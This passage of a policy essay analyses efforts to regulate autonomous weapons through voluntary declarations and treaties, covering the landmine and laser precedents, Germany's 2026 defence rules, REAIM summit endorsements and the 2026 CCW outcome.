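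Governments and the Red Cross did most of the work to ban blinding laser weapons. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects of blinding, and governments gradually came to see blinding as cruel. The United States first opposed a ban, then led the effort for one and adopted a national policy of not using such weapons. CCW members agreed on the ban in October 1995.

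Mines were harder to ban, because armies had long considered them legal and indispensable. Campaigners gathered data from field hospitals, showed photographs of people who had lost limbs, and cited studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of conflicts. After CCW members agreed only on weak limits, Canada led negotiations outside the UN, where a two-thirds majority was enough and only supporters of a ban had full voting rights. States signed the treaty in December 1997, after 14 months of talks without China, India and Russia.

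Autonomy is a harder target for a campaign than landmines were. It causes no characteristic injury and has no recognisable shape, so campaigners have no photograph to show and no distinct category of weapon to ban. It doesn't necessarily violate the law of war either. In 2020 only 30 CCW members backed a ban, most of them from the Global South, and no government had taken the lead as Canada did on landmines.

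Rosert and Sauer concluded that the campaign was copying old successes too closely. They recommended that it argue from human dignity, ask for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon, and stay in the CCW while pressing for majority votes, which the convention's rules allow in theory. The advice to stay was the most doubtful. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that campaigners against mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt, while those against autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles. Rosert and Sauer thought too few states were ready to follow campaigners out, but by 2023 Sauer saw no point in waiting for the CCW.

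Both earlier campaigns in the comparison succeeded. Without a failed one to compare them with, it is hard to say which factors were decisive, and the two scholars do not claim to rank them. They also did not examine voluntary texts specifically.

Still, their cases contain evidence for both sides. The American policy on lasers preceded the laser ban, and an American moratorium on mine exports and a Belgian ban on mines preceded the mine treaty. Voluntary steps can therefore prepare the way for law. But in each case the government gave something up, which an endorser of the Declaration need not do. The mine case also counts against the fear that a weak agreement makes everyone complacent, because the CCW's weak limits drove campaigners and friendly governments to seek a stronger treaty elsewhere.

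### What Sauer's arguments support

Sauer has not applied his arguments to REAIM or the Declaration, so the following is inference.

Sauer's 2021 plan for the Geneva talks supports much of the case for voluntary texts. He wanted states to agree first on the principle of human control, then share best practices and case studies of particular weapons and missions, and finally work out standards for different situations, such as minimum requirements for the displays and controls that operators use. He called the CCW a "norm incubator" that would have been useful even if no treaty came out of it. Endorsers of the Declaration could run the same case studies, but they would do so without having agreed on the principle of human control, which Sauer meant the exchange to put into practice.

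Sauer's argument about dignity supports the critics. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that if campaigners object to autonomous weapons only because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers, the weapons become acceptable once they can. A text about testing and training encourages the same conclusion, which Sauer rejects.

The critics can also use Sauer's account of where political will comes from. He expected little from the great powers and hoped instead for public pressure, citing the campaign's own polling, in which 61% of people worldwide opposed autonomous weapons in 2018. If a declaration persuades those people that their governments have dealt with the problem, it removes the pressure he was counting on.

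Sauer gives the critics less support for their distinction between asking whether a weapon is acceptable and asking how to use it. For a frigate's missile defence or an anti-tank mine, he mostly asks how to use it: against what, where and for how long. The distinction fits his position on weapons that target people, but it fits his position on other weapons much less well.

### Three questions of fact

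Much of this dispute is about effects, so evidence could narrow it. One question is whether voluntary texts change what armed forces do. American reviews and tests are weak evidence that they do, because the United States had its own directive before it wrote the Declaration. Stronger evidence would come from endorsers that had no policy and then introduced reviews, training or an off switch because they had signed. Outsiders may struggle to identify such cases, since each government chooses what to publish.

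It is also unclear whether the major powers will follow these texts once restraint becomes inconvenient. The Japan Times reported that experts saw no guarantee the Seoul endorsers would adhere to the Blueprint. The Declaration also depends heavily on the United States. Within two months of its launch, CNAS (2023) warned that it could "die on the vine" without significant American effort. The same question applies to treaties. Rosert and Sauer credited the mine ban with influencing even states that never joined, but they wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before several European members announced in 2025 that they would leave the ban.

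The hardest question to settle is whether voluntary texts slow treaty talks. The Geneva talks had stalled well before the first REAIM summit in 2023, and their consensus rule explains much of the deadlock. To show dilution, critics would need to find governments that endorsed a voluntary text and then pushed less for binding rules, or cited the text as a reason to wait. Supporters would need evidence of the opposite, such as a government that moved from endorsing a declaration to backing a treaty, or negotiators who used a declaration's wording in a treaty draft.

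## What the record shows about the effect of voluntary commitments

Germany is a good test of whether voluntary commitments change what armed forces do, because it had no official strategy on weapon autonomy when it endorsed the Political Declaration and has since written rules. The rules are in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a concept paper from the German defence ministry (BMVg) that took effect on 9 April 2026 and covers all of the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons.

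### What the German rules require

The ministry's main point is that human control differs from human interaction. A person should take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires this. Less involvement may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a town.

So the ministry does not ask for a person to approve each attack. It lists what people must do, "among other things", to keep control of a weapon with autonomous functions:

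- have suitable training, and understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it
- evaluate and monitor its reliability
- set the rules for its use and the limits of each mission, including the objective, the types of target, the duration and the area
- test and certify it, and protect it against unwanted access
- carry out the legal review that the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons
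- take responsibility for the decision to use it and for any violation of international humanitarian law
- keep it within a responsible human chain of command

This covers two parts of meaningful human control: foreseeing a weapon's effects and answering for the result. The list omits the third, being able to intervene once the weapon is running. Even the Political Declaration mentions switching off a misbehaving system as an example of a safeguard.

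The list also contains no ban on weapons that target people. The ministry says that Germany takes part in international efforts to regulate or outlaw "lethal autonomous weapon systems", but it defines these very narrowly. Such a weapon's main purpose must be to use lethal force against people alone. It must also perceive, assess, decide, act rationally, evaluate and learn without human influence or control. A drone that hunted soldiers by their body heat would fall outside this definition if its software did not learn, and arguably if an officer had told it where to search.

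The ministry gave Eckert two examples of what it has in mind. In one, after a human has released a ship's defences, they fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves. In the other, a weapon lays down suppressive fire on enemy positions without further human interaction, to rescue isolated soldiers. A spokeswoman said the decision to use force remains with people, but did not specify which steps of an attack a person has to decide.

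In 2020 the German government told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon. Eckert concludes that Germany now understands human control more broadly, and the wording supports this. Practice may have changed less, since German forces already had defensive systems that could fire automatically.

### Sauer's response

Sauer welcomed new German rules on weapon autonomy in two articles in July 2026. The first, whose title he gives in English as "Finally: Proper Rules for Dealing with Weapon Autonomy", appeared on 15 July in Tagesspiegel Background, a briefing service for specialists. "Bye bye, human in the loop: (Endlich) neue Regeln für Waffenautonomie" ("(Finally) new rules for weapon autonomy") appeared a day later in the journal Internationale Politik. A "human in the loop" is a person who has to approve each attack. Sauer wrote the second article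 with Vanessa Vohs, with whom he had called for a national directive in 2022.

The articles are probably about the April concept. At the end of May, the security newsletter Security.Table (*Edition 477*) had already described the ministry's guidelines as a move away from "human-in-the-loop". Judging by the articles' titles, Sauer was almost certainly pleased overall, though he may have had reservations.

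Sauer's earlier work suggests why he would approve. He never wanted a person to confirm every shot from a frigate, and he thinks an operator who approves a target every few seconds has no real control. The ministry's limits on area, duration and target type are also close to his own.

But in his 2023 call for a German guideline, Sauer wanted the Bundeswehr to renounce weapons that target only people, and the ministry's list does not do this. The suppressive fire is a hard case for him too. His 2023 rules might allow it, because the weapon would aim at a position and not at bodies it had recognised. Yet there are soldiers in the position, and no human would decide at that moment whether to kill them. He has the same difficulty with the crew of a tank that drives over a mine.

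### Where the German rules came from

The ministry writes that Germany has made a political commitment to human judgement and control appropriate to the context. It cites the February 2025 Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems, which is also voluntary. The ministry then turned this commitment into an instruction that it "must" ensure such judgement and control over weapons with autonomous functions.

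Germany made a non-binding promise in Paris and wrote it into the rules for its own forces about a year later, which supports the view that voluntary commitments matter. However, BMVg mentions REAIM and the American declaration only in a footnote listing initiatives to which Germany has contributed.

Some of the content resembles the Political Declaration. The ministry wants to prevent unintended discrimination but leaves room for the needs of military reconnaissance, much as the Declaration deals only with "unintended" bias. Transparency is mainly for people inside the organisation. Qualified staff who were not directly involved in developing a system must validate it, and revalidate it after any retraining. Personnel must also be able to spot implausible recommendations.

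NATO is a simpler explanation for most of this. The alliance has principles for the responsible use of AI, which cover lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability and bias. The ministry checks AI systems against them before anyone may use them, and it plans to adopt NATO's assessment toolkit if the alliance's tests go well. Germany would probably have written similar rules on testing and training without the American text.

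The Paris promise also may not have made the rules stricter. An attack that no human approves is easier to reconcile with "context-appropriate" control than with the government's 2020 language. The promise was hardly the only influence, since the ministry expects opponents to hand more decisions to machines. It tells officials to count the risks of not using AI, including inferiority to the enemy, and to avoid significantly restricting or delaying responsible use.

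Evidence from one country cannot settle whether the Declaration changes practice, and a NATO member is a weak test case because the Declaration's influence is hard to separate from that of the alliance's own principles. A new review procedure in Malawi or Singapore would be better evidence. Neither country has alliance principles to follow, so a reference to the Declaration in its rules would suggest more influence than a footnote in a German document.

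### The A Coruña summit

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 and produced another non-binding text. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 governments present had signed it by the closing day, and 39 had signed according to a later count. Neither the United States nor China signed. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, much like Sauer's security dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their rivals go unrestricted.

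In The Hague, 57 states endorsed the summit text, compared with 61 in Seoul and 39 in A Coruña. As a share of the governments present, support fell from about 71% to 64% and then 46%. These figures are weak evidence of a trend because the texts differ, and a government that accepts general principles may refuse more specific ones. Fewer states could even have signed because the text was better.

The summit totals also depend on how endorsements were counted. In The Hague, states apparently counted as endorsers unless they opted out. If the later hosts asked governments to sign up actively, the total could have fallen without any government changing its mind. Attendance also varied, and late endorsements can change a total after the press has reported it. By contrast, the Political Declaration's count, which rose from 32 to about 58, is a running total for one text, so it can fall only if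 governments withdraw.

Which states endorsed the REAIM texts is more informative than how many did. China endorsed the first text but neither of the next two. The United States endorsed the first two but not the third, and Russia has endorsed none. As of 2026, the newest text therefore lacked the support of the three powers whose weapons would matter most in the "flash war" that Sauer fears.

### The United States and its own declaration

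The United States' refusal of a new text does not mean that it has abandoned the Political Declaration, but its position on the Declaration is unclear. It hosted a first meeting of the endorsers in March 2024, and whether those meetings continue is uncertain. In April 2026 Germany still listed the Declaration among the initiatives it has contributed to, which suggests that at least one endorser has not abandoned it.

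American diplomats have meanwhile resisted stronger language in the CCW's expert group, which held its last session under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The 128 member states agreed on a text early the next morning. According to Fersen, the United States wanted flexibility above all on the exercise of human judgement. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said changes in the last hours had considerably weakened three years of work, including the definition of an autonomous weapon and the protection of civilians.

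The Political Declaration's drafters removed the phrase about appropriate human judgement in 2023, so the United States could oppose equivalent language in Geneva without breaking any of its commitments under the Declaration. The Declaration gives other governments very little to hold Washington to on the question Sauer cares about most.

Stronger evidence would be a case in which a major power delayed or gave up a weapon because of a voluntary commitment. Ministries seldom publish such decisions, so the lack of a well-known example does not prove that it never happens, but supporters are still asking others to take much of their case on trust.

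### Two tracks at the General Assembly

Campaigners feared that voluntary initiatives would distract governments from the United Nations. Since 2024 the General Assembly has in fact taken up both subjects.

Resolution 79/62, on autonomous weapons, passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Resolution 79/239, passed later that month in 2024, covers military AI in general. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, proposed it. A second resolution on military AI, 80/58, followed in 2025, and governments met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss the subject.

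The sponsors of REAIM took their subject to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote, including Russia, which the Dutch had not invited to the Hague summit. This supports the claim that voluntary processes can feed into the UN, but it does not show that they lead to law, because neither of the 2024 resolutions opened treaty negotiations. Critics could also object that diplomats now have one more forum to attend.

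Support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons barely changed, from 164 votes in favour in 2023 to 166 in 2024, although abstentions rose from 8 to 15. One might expect support to have fallen if voluntary texts were drawing governments away from UN action. The comparison is rough, since the 2023 figure comes from the General Assembly's disarmament committee and the resolutions called for different things. Voting for consultations also commits a government to far less than voting for a ban.

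### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The September text went to a CCW review conference in November. Early that month, the Bundestag research service thought a binding protocol unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed it. On 17 November, during the conference, Marxsen urged Germany to press hard for international regulation.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional. Negotiators told NPR that this was better than nothing and proved that UN disarmament talks could still function. The ICRC had called for binding rules before the talks began, and many humanitarian organisations and governments had hoped for much more.

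Treaty supporters kept open the possibility of binding rules but got no commitment to them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames the weak result on opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) is harsher, saying the effort to make rules has "run aground".

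That seems too strong. After 12 years of formal and informal talks, the members have agreed for the first time to start developing rules. But under the consensus rule any of them can still block the result in 2028, and the compromise does not oblige the United States or Russia to accept a treaty.

### Did the voluntary texts slow the talks?

Voluntary commitments cannot explain the position of the two main opponents of binding rules. Russia endorsed neither the REAIM texts nor the Political Declaration, so it was not using them as an excuse. The United States opposed a treaty before it wrote the Declaration. It still opposed binding rules in Geneva in 2026, and the talks may now end in another voluntary text, as the critics had feared. But the US opposition looks like a continuation of its old policy rather than an effect of the Declaration.

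Germany fits the critics' theory better. It endorsed the Political Declaration and the Paris text, adopted looser language on human control at home, and then argued in Geneva that a human need not have permanent direct control. Its government once spoke of outlawing these weapons and now wants more leeway. The critics would have a strong case if several other endorsers had moved the same way and similar countries that endorsed nothing had not.

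The German evidence does not support so strong a claim. Russia's war against Ukraine and the spread of drones gave Germany reasons to want autonomous weapons regardless of what it had signed. Germany has also not dropped international rules altogether. With France, it wants all CCW members to commit to conditions for human control much like those in its own concept.

Those conditions might be the best example of a voluntary text shaping the negotiations, since the ministry takes their central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", from the Paris Declaration. But Eckert describes the phrase as common among specialists, so it may have come into the Declaration from the Geneva talks. Even if a CCW agreement includes the phrase, Sauer's question will remain unanswered, because each government could decide which contexts need a human to choose the target.
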